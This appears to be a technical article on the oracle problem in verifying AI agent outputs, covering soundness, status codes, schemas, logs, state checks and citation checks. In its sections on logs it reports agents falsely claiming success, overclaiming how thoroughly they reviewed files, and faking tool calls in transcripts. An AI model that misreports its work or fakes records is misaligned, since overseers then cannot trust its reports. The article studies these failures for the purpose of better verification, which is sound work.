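# The oracle problem in automated verification of AI agent outputs

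## What a test oracle is and what makes a check sound

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that decides whether what a program did is acceptable. Often no reliable oracle is available, because the right answer may be unknown in advance or impractical to work out for every case. Testers call this the oracle problem, and it now matters to anyone who gives work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as search, code execution or web services. It might issue a refund, repair a program or write a report with references. Somebody then has to accept the result or send it back. Redoing the whole task to check it would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so organisations automate simpler checks, such as whether the web service returned a success code or whether a cited link opens. These checks observe something real,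 but it is less obvious what anyone can conclude from a pass. Software testers developed a vocabulary for that question long before AI agents existed.

### Agents and the evidence they hand over

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe an agent's run as a trajectory, a step-by-step record. Each step contains the model's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action the system carries out, and the result returned by the environment. Repairing a fault in a software project often takes more than 40 steps. Evidence here means anything the agent provides, from this record or alongside it, to support a claim, such as logs, tool results, citations, test results or a proof.

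Suppose a shop gives full refunds within 14 days and 40% refunds after that. A customer returns a $120 order after 20 days, so $48 is due. The shop's returns agent refunds the full $120 and reports "full refund under the 30-day policy", with a link to the policy page.

Nothing in this run crashes, the payment goes through, and the link leads to a real page on the shop's site. The shop still loses $72 because only some of the claims in one short report are true.

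| Claim in the agent's report | True? |
|---|---|
| The customer received $120 | Yes |
| The policy page exists | Yes |
| The policy page promises full refunds for 30 days | No |
| The shop owed this customer $120 | No |

Huo and colleagues call the oracle problem "especially acute" for agents because an agent may answer the same request differently on each run, with every answer acceptable, and what counts as acceptable may depend on who asked. A conventional test fixes an input and compares the output with one expected value. For an agent, an exact comparison rejects acceptable answers, while a looser one lets errors through. Agents can also fail without raising an error. An ordinary program may throw an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can misread an instruction in its first step and continue to a wrong result many steps later.

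Evidence can also be accurate but come from a different execution. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, requires that the evidence a check receives correspond to the execution being assessed. A genuine payment record from another customer's order fails this requirement. The survey also describes VET, a system that uses proofs to authenticate an output relative to a declared agent configuration. In the refund example, such a proof could establish that the shop's own agent produced the sentence about a 30-day policy, but the sentence would still be false.

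### Programs with no known answer

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) describes a routine in which a tester picks an input, determines the expected outcome, runs the program and compares the actual outcome with the expected one. The oracle is the mechanism that predicts the outcome and makes the comparison. Testing in this form assumes that such a mechanism is always available.

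Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper on "non-testable programs" covers cases where that assumption fails, including programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". A tester who already had the answer would not need such a program. Patel and Hierons note that researchers now use "non-testable system" and "oracle problem" interchangeably. Many agent tasks are also meant to find an unknown answer. Anyone who reads the policy can compute the $48 refund, but people usually commission a research report because they do not know what it should conclude.

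The output of a "non-testable" program can still be partly checked. The software-testing site DevelopSense illustrates this point of Weyuker's with the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1. A tester who doesn't know the cosine of 72 can still reject an answer of 4.2, but the same range check would accept 0.5, which is also wrong. Similarly, a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order would block the $500 payment but allow the $120 one.

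### The definitions of sound and complete

Barr and colleagues formalize these intuitions. They use *a* to stand for everything a tester did to a system and everything the tester observed in response. The first part includes explicit inputs, configuration and the contents of a database. The second includes the output, the state of the database afterwards, the running time and even the heat the machine gives off. In the refund example, *a* would contain the customer's request, the shop's records, the agent's report and the payment.

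An oracle D is a function that maps *a* to true (pass) or false (fail). It is a partial function, which means that for some *a* it may return no verdict at all. The ground truth G is another oracle, an imaginary one, which always returns a verdict and is always right. Two implications then connect them:

- D is **sound** if D(a) ⇒ G(a). Whenever the check passes something, that thing is right.
- D is **complete** if G(a) ⇒ D(a). Whenever something is right, the check passes it.

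An unsound check can accept a wrong output (a false pass), and an incomplete check can reject a right one (a false alarm). A pass from a sound check therefore proves that the output is right, though a failure may be a false alarm. A failure from a complete check proves that the output is wrong. The cosine range check is complete because it never rejects a right answer, but it is unsound because it accepts any wrong answer between −1 and 1, so a pass proves very little.

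Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a check that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) found that an oracle that returned "true" for all programs satisfied Gourlay's earlier theory of testing, which required only that a correct program pass every test. They closed this gap by introducing a second predicate, corr_t(t, p, s), which holds when program *p* behaves as specification *s* demands on test *t*. An oracle *o* is then sound for that program, specification and test if o(t, p) ⇒ corr_t(t, p, s), and complete if corr_t(t, p, s) ⇒ o(t, p). Barr's definitions have the same form.

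Staats and colleagues also judged that most real oracles are designed to be complete but don't always succeed. For example, an oracle that checks for exactly 1⅓ will reject 1.3334, though the application may need no more precision than that. They considered sound oracles rare, because an oracle usually observes only part of a program's output or stored state and misses any fault that shows up elsewhere. Checks on agents have much the same problem, since one that reads only the final message of a 40-step run observes very little of what the agent did.

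Barr and colleagues concede that G "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases", so nobody can establish soundness in general by comparing D's verdicts with G's. One has to argue for it from what the check observes, or estimate it on cases where the right verdict is known by other means.

Some checks, such as a model judge (a language model asked to decide whether an output is right), may also change their verdict from one run to the next. Barr and colleagues therefore define a probabilistic oracle as sound if it accepts an output with probability above ½ + ε only when the output is right, where ε is a margin large enough to matter. Repeated sampling can then raise confidence in the verdict to any desired level. But the condition is demanding. A judge that accepts the incorrect $120 refund nine times out of ten violates it, and more votes would only make the wrong verdict look more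 certain.

### Sound for which claim?

Staats and colleagues define an oracle's soundness with respect to a specification, *s*. For the work of agents, it is more natural to speak of a claim than a specification, but we still can't call a check sound until we have said what a pass is meant to establish.

Suppose a script opens the agent's link and confirms that the shop's policy page loads. The script is sound for the claim that the page exists, but unsound for the claim that the page promises full refunds for 30 days, because it passes whatever the page says. If the server is briefly down, the script is also incomplete for the first claim, because the check fails even though the page exists.

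A standard example from programming has the same structure. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test that checks whether each list returned by a sorting function is in order. A function that silently drops elements still passes. The check is sound for the claim "this list is in order" but not for "this is the input list, sorted". To support the second claim, the tester must also confirm that the output is a rearrangement of the input. Even then, the results cover only the lists tested. "The function sorts correctly" is a claim about every possible list, just as "the agent handles refunds correctly" is a claim about more than one customer.

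The written specification may itself be wrong. Staats and colleagues use *s* for the software's true requirements, which a requirements document can misstate. If the shop changed its terms last week and forgot to update the policy page, a check against the page is sound for the claim that the refund matches the page, but not for the claim that the refund is what the shop now owes.

Some claims concern the agent rather than its work, such as whether it reported honestly. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) argues that neither the outcome of the task nor the final report settles that question. A tester needs evidence of what the system had concluded when it made its report. Without it, a tester can mistake a factual error for dishonesty or miss a dishonest report. In the refund case, comparing $120 with $48 exposes the overpayment, but it doesn't show whether the agent misread the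 policy or noted the 14-day limit in its reasoning and then reported 30 days. The paper's most direct test compares the position in the model's reasoning trace with the position in its report. This assumes that the trace represents what the model concluded.

### A second meaning of "sound"

Elsewhere in the testing literature, "sound" can have nearly the opposite meaning. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) calls a test unsound if it fails on an output that the specification permits. In Barr's terms, that is a false alarm, so the test is incomplete. (A property-based test checks a stated property on many generated inputs; the sorting test above is one.) In the paper's example, a model wrote a test for a cumulative-sum function that required the output to always have the same shape as the input. The documentation guarantees this only under certain conditions,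 so the test failed on a correct result. Similarly, in model-based conformance testing, a sound test suite never fails a conforming system.

Of 3,110 test functions that models wrote for the 2023 paper, 814 ran on the real library without a runtime error or a failed assertion, and human raters judged 173 of 219 sampled assertions to be sound. Both results concern false alarms, not how often the tests would miss a fault. To measure missed faults, the researchers had a model write broken versions of the library functions, each violating a known property, and counted how many properties had a test that detected the violation.

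Naziri and colleagues reproduce the prompt for a tool called Agentic-PBT, which uses "sound" in yet another sense. There, a sound test "tests only inputs expected by the code", a condition that covers the test's inputs but not its verdict. The prompt also instructs the model to revise any test whose failure looks like a false alarm, but some false alarms still got through. The tool's developers reviewed 50 of its 984 reported failures, drawn from those that a model had ranked as most promising, and judged 28 to be real bugs.

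In what follows "sound" always has Barr's meaning, that a check gives no false passes.

### Four families of oracle

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by how testers obtain a verdict.

*Specified oracles* (317 publications) judge behaviour against a formal specification. This may be a mathematical model of the whole system or just an assertion, a true-or-false condition that a programmer places at one point in the code. For the shop, the assertion could be that the refund after day 14 equals 0.4 times the price. The survey lists three obstacles: usually no formal specification exists, any that does exist leaves out details that matter, and someone must still translate between its terms and the concrete output. In the refund case, this translation includes agreeing on whether "after 20 days" counts from the purchase or the delivery.

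*Derived oracles* (245) draw on other material, such as documentation, earlier versions of the program or records of past runs. They include pseudo-oracles, which are separately built programs whose output testers compare with the tested program's, and metamorphic relations, which are conditions that must hold between the outputs for related inputs. Models now write many oracles that make such comparisons. Naziri and colleagues found that 41% of the oracles in Agentic-PBT's tests compared an output with another run or another implementation.

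Past behaviour is an unreliable guide to correct behaviour. The tool Daikon runs a program on a set of inputs and records the conditions that held every time, which later runs must then satisfy. Barr and colleagues class the resulting oracle as unsound. If the refund agent had wrongly paid full refunds at 20 days all month, such a check would learn the mistake as a rule. People can filter the learned conditions, but not reliably. In an experiment on Java programs cited in the survey, they misclassified half of Daikon's incorrect conditions.

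*Implicit oracles* (76) rely on general knowledge that certain events, such as a crash or a memory error, are nearly always faults. They need no specification or domain knowledge, so the same check works on almost any program. For the refund, an implicit oracle checks that the payment service reported no error. Implicit oracles are poorly suited to agents that fail quietly. They can also raise false alarms, since a crash can be the desired behaviour of a system built to find crashes.

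The last family covers cases where no automated oracle exists and a human has to judge (56). Researchers try to reduce this labour by cutting redundant tests or making the remaining ones easier to read. In one set of case studies, people judged test strings faster and more accurately when the strings resembled natural language. Barr and colleagues add that one could, philosophically, treat a human verdict as correct by definition, which makes correctness subjective. That might be acceptable for the tone of an apology to a customer, but not for the amount, which the policy fixes regardless of the reviewer's opinion.

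### What a verdict rests on

The four families date from before language models could write oracles or act as them. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies of models doing either, and sorted the studies differently, by what one would cite to defend the verdict. They call this the source of authority, and distinguish it from the oracle's form (an assertion, say) and from the mechanism that computes pass or fail.

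The running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. It correctly returns false for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. But the judgment that this output is correct could be based on the written rule, a second calendar program, what the function returned last year, or what a language model learned about leap years in training. Two assertions with identical text can have different bases, and the code would not show the difference.

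The review distinguishes seven sources. The last column of the table applies them to the refund.

| Source of authority | Family in Barr and colleagues | Studies with this main source | What one would point to for the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Specified | 35 | The shop's written policy |
| Current implementation | Derived | 17 | What the refund code now pays |
| Separate reference program | Derived | 5 | A second refund calculator |
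| Earlier version | Derived | 2 | What last year's system paid |
| Crashes and malformed output | Implicit | 0 | No error from the payment service |
| A person's criteria | Human | 7 | A manager's instructions for this review |
| The model's own knowledge | None | 17 | What a model has learned about refunds |

Only the source in the bottom row is new. A model that judges the agent's report without opening the policy page can rely only on its training. Thirty-day refund windows are common, so the false claim would look plausible. Mughal and Bilal warn that an oracle of this kind can be wrong without any sign of the error. They also classify documentation differently from Barr and colleagues, which matters for agents. Barr and colleagues put ordinary prose documentation among the derived oracles, whereas Mughal and Bilal count any explicit, inspectable description of intended behaviour as a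 specification, which includes the shop's policy page.

On this view, "LLM as a judge" specifies a check's mechanism but not its source. Of the 22 studies that used a model judge, nine relied mainly on the model's own knowledge, eight on a specification, and five on other sources. A judge with the policy page and a judge without it may both call the $120 "incorrect", but only the first judge's verdict can be defended by quoting the 14-day rule.

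A related worry is that the party being tested may supply the authority for the test. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) treats tests that agents produce as evidence for a decision to release software, and examines when that evidence is independent. Mughal and Bilal's second row shows the danger, because an oracle based on the authority of the current code can catch later changes but not a bug that is already there.

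The scheme's ordering of sources is conceptual. Mughal and Bilal say that they measured no error rates, and that a defective specification can be worse in practice than a well-tested reference program. They also left out studies that test language models themselves, so their counts describe models as checkers of ordinary software, and applying the scheme to agents' refunds and reports goes beyond their data. The errors reported in the 83 studies lean towards false passes. Weak or missing assertions, too loose to detect the faults they should, are mentioned in 38 studies, and assertions so strict that they reject correct behaviour in 11. These figures count papers that mention a problem, so the true frequencies could differ. Few of the studies could measure those frequencies, as 52 judged their oracles against known ones, while 13 planted faults to see whether the oracle would catch them.

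## Status codes, schema validation and agents' own logs

The easiest checks to run on the refund agent use signals the shop already has. The payment service returns a status code, a validator confirms that the agent's data has the right form, and the agent logs its work. All three checks would pass the $120 refund, although the shop owed only $48.

### What a success code promises

Agents usually reach web services over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use. A client sends a request with a method, such as GET to read data, POST to submit it or DELETE to remove it. The server replies with a three-digit status code and usually some content, called the body. Under RFC 9110, the HTTP standard, a code from 200 to 299 means that the server "successfully received, understood, and accepted" the request. The most common one, 200, means more specifically that the request succeeded.

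All of this concerns the request the agent made, whether or not it was the right one. The payment service received a request to refund $120 and refunded $120, so 200 was the correct code, as it would have been if the agent had requested $48 and the service had refunded that amount.

Some success codes guarantee less than that. A 202 code means that the server has accepted a request but hasn't finished processing it. RFC 9110 calls this response "intentionally noncommittal", because the server may never act on the request and HTTP has no way to send a second code later. Suppose the payment service queues refunds for a nightly batch. A script that treats every code in the 200s as "refund paid" will count a refund as paid even if the batch later rejects it. RFC 9110 recommends that a 202 response point to a page that tracks the request's progress, but this only helps if the script reads that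 page.

A server can return status code 200 even when the requested action fails. For a POST request, the HTTP standard puts the outcome of the action in the response body, so a payment service can decline a refund and return 200 with the body `{"status": "declined"}`. The 200 shows only that the exchange of messages succeeded. Some websites also return 200 with a "page not found" message, which misleads any link checker that reads only the code.

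Status codes from 500 to 599 cover errors that the server itself has detected. Researchers who test web services automatically have mostly counted 500 responses as faults, according to Sahin and Arcuri (2026) in *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios*. To find faults that produce no such response, they added nine checks of HTTP behaviour to EvoMaster, a program that generates test requests. The checks caught every fault they had planted in nine artificial services and found 166 existing faults in 36 real ones. One check detects services that answer a DELETE request with a success code but still return the item afterwards.

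Programs that run on a command line have a similar signal. Each ends with a number called an exit code, and by convention 0 means success, though the programmer decides what counts as success. Coding agents depend on exit codes when they run tests. If an agent misspells a test's name, the test runner may find nothing to run. The Python tool pytest then exits with code 5, but Go's standard test command exits with 0 and a note that there were no tests to run. Python's built-in runner also returned 0 in this situation until version 3.12. So an exit code of 0 can mean that every test passed or that no test ran. (What a real pass establishes about the code is a separate matter.)

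An agent can misread text output in the same way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran Biome, a tool that checks source code, and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." The remaining line shows that the check ran, but Biome can print it alongside a list of errors. A later run found a formatting error.

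### What a schema checks

Agents often hand over their results as JSON, a text format in which every value has a named field. A schema lists the fields that must be present, the type of each and the range of permitted values. Here is the refund agent's record:

```json
{
  "order_id": "A-2207",
  "days_since_purchase": 20,
  "order_total": 120.00,
  "refund_amount": 120.00,
  "currency": "USD",
  "reason": "full refund under the 30-day policy"
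}
```

Suppose the schema requires all six fields. The order number and the reason must be text, the number of days must be a whole number of at least 0, both amounts must be between 0 and 1,000, and the currency must be USD or EUR. The record satisfies every rule, and would still do so if the agent had written 48.00 as the refund amount.

The shop could add the assertion that a refund after day 14 equals 0.4 times the order total, which would catch the error. But this rule restates the shop's policy rather than checking form, so someone has to write it and update it whenever the policy changes. It also works only if the other fields are correct. If the agent had entered 12 days instead of 20, the $120 refund would have passed.

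Frameworks that force a model's output to fit a schema can get even the form wrong. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), which tests such frameworks, calls one over-constrained if it rejects JSON that the schema permits, and under-constrained if it allows JSON that the schema forbids. For the claim "this output fits the schema", these faults correspond to incompleteness and unsoundness respectively. The benchmark measures how often outputs comply with the schema, but a compliant output can still contain incorrect values.

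Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every field in each answer with a value that people had worked out from the text. The texts were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents that software had converted to text, and meeting transcripts. For each kind of text, the table shows the model that got the most field values right.

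| Text | Model | Answers that fit the schema | Field values exactly right | Answers with every field right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | Under 1% |

Another model, GPT-5.4, matched the schema in 99.9% of its answers about Wikipedia passages but got every field right in 48.6%. A check that only validated the schema would therefore have accepted about as many wrong records as right ones.

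Strict scoring accounts for part of the gap. "United States" counts as wrong when the expected value is "American", and so does a list with the right items in a different order. On a score that gives credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 rises from 82.5% to 88.7% on the Wikipedia passages. Other mismatches are plain errors. In one meeting, the participants gave their target market as "15 to 35 years", and a model filled in "25 to 35", which still fits the schema because it is also text.

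Enforcing the schema did little to make the values more accurate. Singh and colleagues reran three models on the meeting transcripts with software that enforces the schema as the model writes. The share of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers that fitted the schema rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, but its share of correct values rose only from 23.7% to 27.0%. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on both measures. The researchers work for JigsawStack, a vendor in this field, and they switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. Newer models that reason before they answer may get more values right, but wrong values would still pass schema validation.

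### The argument from shared features

The trouble with the status code and the schema has the same structure, and it applies to any check.

1. A check computes its verdict from certain features of an output and from nothing else.
2. For the claim at issue, some true output and some false output have those features in common.
3. The check therefore gives both outputs the same verdict.

In the notation of Barr and colleagues, let φ(a) stand for the features that the check D reads from output *a*. If φ(a) = φ(b), then D(a) = D(b), even when the ground truth G passes *a* and fails *b*. If that shared verdict is a pass, D accepts a false output and is unsound. If it is anything else, D does not accept a true output and is incomplete. No check that reads only φ can therefore be both sound and complete for that claim.

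The first premise holds by definition, as long as the features include everything the check consults, such as a policy page it opens. It also covers checks with a random element, such as a model judge. These may give the two outputs different verdicts in a single trial, but each output has the same chance of passing.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which one has to establish separately for each claim by finding a pair. For the claim "the shop owed this amount", the refunds of $48 and $120 are such a pair, because both return 200 and both fit the schema. For the claim "the server returned 200", no pair exists and a status-code check is sound, because the claim is about the feature that the check reads.

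Combining several checks helps only if at least one of them examines something that differs between the two outputs. Checking the status code, the schema and whether the log is tidy doesn't distinguish the $48 output from the $120 one, however many times the shop repeats those checks, but using the purchase date together with the written policy does.

The argument shows that errors are possible, but not how common they are. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) gives figures for a related claim, that the records of an agent's run are sufficient to hold the agent to account. A record might, for example, lack the policy that applied or contain conflicting identities. Only eight of the benchmark's 64 cases are complete. A check for only the presence of a trace of the run accepted 56 cases, 48 of them wrongly, and a check for the presence of a schema had the same totals. Stricter validators accepted only the eight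 complete cases. The cases are artificial, so these rates are weak evidence of how often real records are deficient, but they show that a check for presence alone can accept many deficient records.

### Whether the cheap checks are still worth running

Status codes and schemas take very little work to check, and a failure often reveals a problem. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) adds that oracles that detect failures at runtime can run through very long test campaigns. Barr and colleagues cite a study by Ricca and Tonella that looked for general anomalies in web applications, such as navigation problems and inconsistent links, and found anomalies and execution failures in 60% of the applications.

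Features that take little compute can even help detect silent errors. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) trained a simple classifier on the wording of customer-service conversations to find runs in which an agent claimed success but the database showed otherwise. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run. When set to flag 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false claims, and half of its alarms were false. It can therefore help decide which runs a person should read first. But it relies on wording, which can change while the facts stay the same. In a preliminary test, rewriting agents' admissions of failure in a confident style changed the classifier's output in roughly 20–25% of cases.

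Simple checks are worth running because they catch some errors with little effort, but a pass is only weak evidence that an output is correct. Suppose that 10 of every 100 refunds are wrong, and that two of the wrong ones and none of the right ones trigger an error code. Of the 98 refunds that pass, eight are still wrong, so a pass lowers the chance of error only from 10% to about 8%. A shop that pays out automatically on a pass is relying on that small improvement.

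A failure code isn't always conclusive either. Under RFC 9110, a request that fails because of a client's mistake should leave the record it tried to modify unchanged. One of the nine checks by Sahin and Arcuri looks for services that return an error but change the record anyway. If the payment service had this fault, it could report a failure after paying the customer, and an agent that tried again could pay twice. The status code can therefore give false alarms as well as false passes for the claim "the customer received the money".

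### Who wrote the log

A log contains much more information than a status code, but how far it can be trusted depends on who wrote it. The refund agent writes its final report, and perhaps notes or a status field while it works. The harness, the software that runs the agent, records each tool call and the response to it. The payment service keeps its own ledger. The agent can report a $120 refund that it never made, but only the payment service can add an entry to the ledger.

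AppWorld is a set of test tasks involving apps for email, shopping and payments. Agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, and separate tests check what changed in the database. Advani examined four agent designs and found that two wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, so checking that field would only have shown that the agent had stopped. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but of their 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, 1,425 (75.8%) were marked "success".

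Those runs used older models, such as GPT-4o. To study newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, Advani used 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, in which agents handle simulated customers. Here too, a program compares the system's final state with the state the task required. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed at the end that it had completed the action. In one, the agent told an airline customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it.

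False claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and nearly half in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. They occurred in about 6% of all runs. The simulated telecom customer can verify the state independently, which may discourage false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on a single domain with 15 cases. Advani identified false claims by searching closing messages for certain phrases, and human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

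An agent can also misreport how much work it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on up to five tasks, 20 times each. In each task, the agent had to review a collection of files, for example to audit a billing service for security problems, and report how it had scoped the review. The researchers then compared the reports with the harness's record of tool calls. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as read if a single line unique to it had appeared in the results of any tool call.

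Even so, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs left at least one file unread. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and only about one in five admitted it. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that had opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. The claim rates also depend on a model's classification of each report, though the file counts came directly from the tool calls.

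The best figure for ordinary work comes from Yang and colleagues, who sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the preceding record of the work, and a second verified the judgments. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%). Some of these claims may have been true, because "unfaithful" includes claims that went further than the record supported.

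A separate collection contains 339 claims that developers challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, though the agents had often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had not uploaded the result to the place the developer had asked for.

These rates of false or unsupported reports don't show that any agent lied, for the reason given in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*.

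### When an agent's note returns as a record

The two kinds of log can be hard to tell apart, because many agents save notes and read them back later. Suppose the refund agent guesses that a customer is entitled to 30 days and saves this in its memory. A week later it looks the customer up, and the guess comes back as a search result with a record number and a date, so it looks like something the shop's system established.

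*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested a simplified version of this with Claude Opus 5. The model had to name the code assigned to an item or abstain, and the only record of that item, a tool result, contained a wrong code. The model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the experiment. It always abstained when given no claim about the item. Labelling the record "unchecked" gave no protection, and the model adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials.

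A wrong code did not have to appear in a tool result for the model to adopt it. In a third experiment, the instructions told the model to inspect two records, one a tool result and the other ordinary text. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result, and in all 60 when it was in the text. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that returned the correct code. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code. That run also had different instructions, so the tool may not fully explain the improvement. All of these results concern one model and one artificial task.

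The harness's record is harder for an agent to falsify, though not impossible, and any log gives independent evidence only if the agent cannot write to it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that the agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 showed clear evidence of fake tool calls.

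### Reading back the state

The more direct approach is to query the system that the agent acted on. After the refund, a script can look up the customer's account and check whether the money is there. Sahin and Arcuri use this method to test whether deletion works. Their program finds a DELETE request that returned a success code, then reads the item, sends the request and reads the item again. If all three steps succeed, the service is faulty, because the second read should have failed. The first read confirms that the item existed before the request.

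For the refund, the script would read the total refunded on the order before and after the agent acts. If the total rises from $0 to $120, the order has received a $120 refund. The result doesn't depend on the agent's report, as long as the script queries the account itself.

Some details can make the comparison unreliable. Sahin and Arcuri send the read request with the same login as the original request, since a different user might get an "access denied" response that has nothing to do with the change. They also have to allow for fields, such as timestamps, that differ on every reading. After a 202 response, the script may need to wait and read again.

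The reading must also be of the right version or record. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had returned a healthy result, but the result listed an older version of the software, and the new version hadn't started. A refund check could go wrong in the same way if it found an earlier $120 refund to the same customer, so it should look up the order number and compare the totals before and after.

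With these precautions, reading back the state is a nearly sound way to check the claim "the customer received $120". It would have exposed the airline agent's $686 refund. But in the shop's case, the agent reported a payment of $120 and the account shows the same amount, so the check confirms the report and does not reveal the overpayment.

Tau2-bench can detect a wrong amount because its tasks come with the required final state. To do the same, the shop would already have to know that it owed $48. Even a correct final state doesn't prove that the agent acted properly. Suppose another customer had returned an order after ten days, and the agent had refunded the full price without looking at the date. The account would show the right amount by luck. According to work by Cao and colleagues, cited by Advani, 27–78% of the runs that the related benchmark tau-bench had counted as successes contained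 breaches of procedure, such as skipped policy checks.

The account contains nothing about what the shop owed. The only evidence about this in the agent's report is a link to the policy page.

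## Checking that a cited source exists

The refund agent gave a single link, but an agent that writes a research report may give a hundred, or a list of scholarly references with no links. The recipient can check whether each link opens, whether each work exists, and whether the listed authors, title and venue (the journal or conference) match the work. None of these checks shows whether the source supports the claim.

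A reference can pass one of the checks and fail another, and each check has its own ways of going wrong.

| Question | Usual check | A cause of false passes | A cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the link open? | Request the page and read the status code | The site sends "page not found" with code 200 | The site blocks automated visitors |
| Does the work exist? | Search bibliographic databases for the title | A database has copied an invented reference from a published paper | The database lacks a real work |
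| Do the details match? | Compare the reference with a database record | The error is in a field that the check skips | The record itself is wrong |

### Dead links and invented links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two collections of links. The first came from ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. They report that it held 53,090 links, although their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The second held 168,021 links from three other models' answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields.

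A program requested every link and counted it as failed if the server returned an error code or did not reply. In the first collection, between 5% and 18% of links failed, depending on the system. In the second, 8.2% failed overall, and the rate varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

A link may fail because the page has disappeared since someone indexed it, which happens to a large share of the web, or because the model made up the address. To tell the two apart, Rao and colleagues looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the page as dead if the archive had a copy from any date, and the link as invented if it had none. By this test, 3–13% of links were invented. The table shows five of the ten systems.

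| System | Did not open | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Dead links are a mildly good sign because they suggest that the system took the address from an outdated search index. GPT-4o had no dead links, which suggests that its failed links did not come from search results, though Rao and colleagues couldn't inspect the system to check. The two "deep research" agents, which search and read in several steps before writing a long report, differ so much that the label is a poor guide to reliability.

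Some newer models produce fewer failed links than older systems did, but others don't. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports one failed link in 2,159 for GPT-5.4, but a 19.2% failure rate for Llama 4 Maverick.

### Why the archive test errs

The archive hasn't saved every page, so a check that treats a page as invented when the archive has no copy will mislabel real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them. The check can also mislabel an invented link as a dead link to a page that once existed, if the archive saved an error message at that address.

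Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds. That seems too confident because, as they note, gaps in the archive push the rates up. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same test but treats links with no archived copy as only likely to be invented.

In the second collection, 7–17% of each model's links returned the code 403 ("forbidden"), mostly links to academic publishers that block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues didn't count these links as failures. To check this decision, they took a sample of 600 links that their checking tool could not classify and had a program open them in a real browser. Of the 383 that had returned 403, 99.7% were not dead.

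However, only 15.9% of the 383 counted as "not dead" displayed the page itself. Nearly all the rest displayed a paywall or a blocking notice. Such a notice shows that the publisher's server is running, but a server can refuse a request without checking whether the article exists. It is therefore sensible to return no verdict on a 403, which the definition of an oracle by Barr and colleagues allows.

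Choices like this can change the results considerably. Reddit also limits automated requests, and 18% of GPT-5.1's links were to Reddit. Rao and colleagues checked some of these links by hand and then counted the Reddit links as working. Counting them as failures would have raised the model's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

### Repairing links

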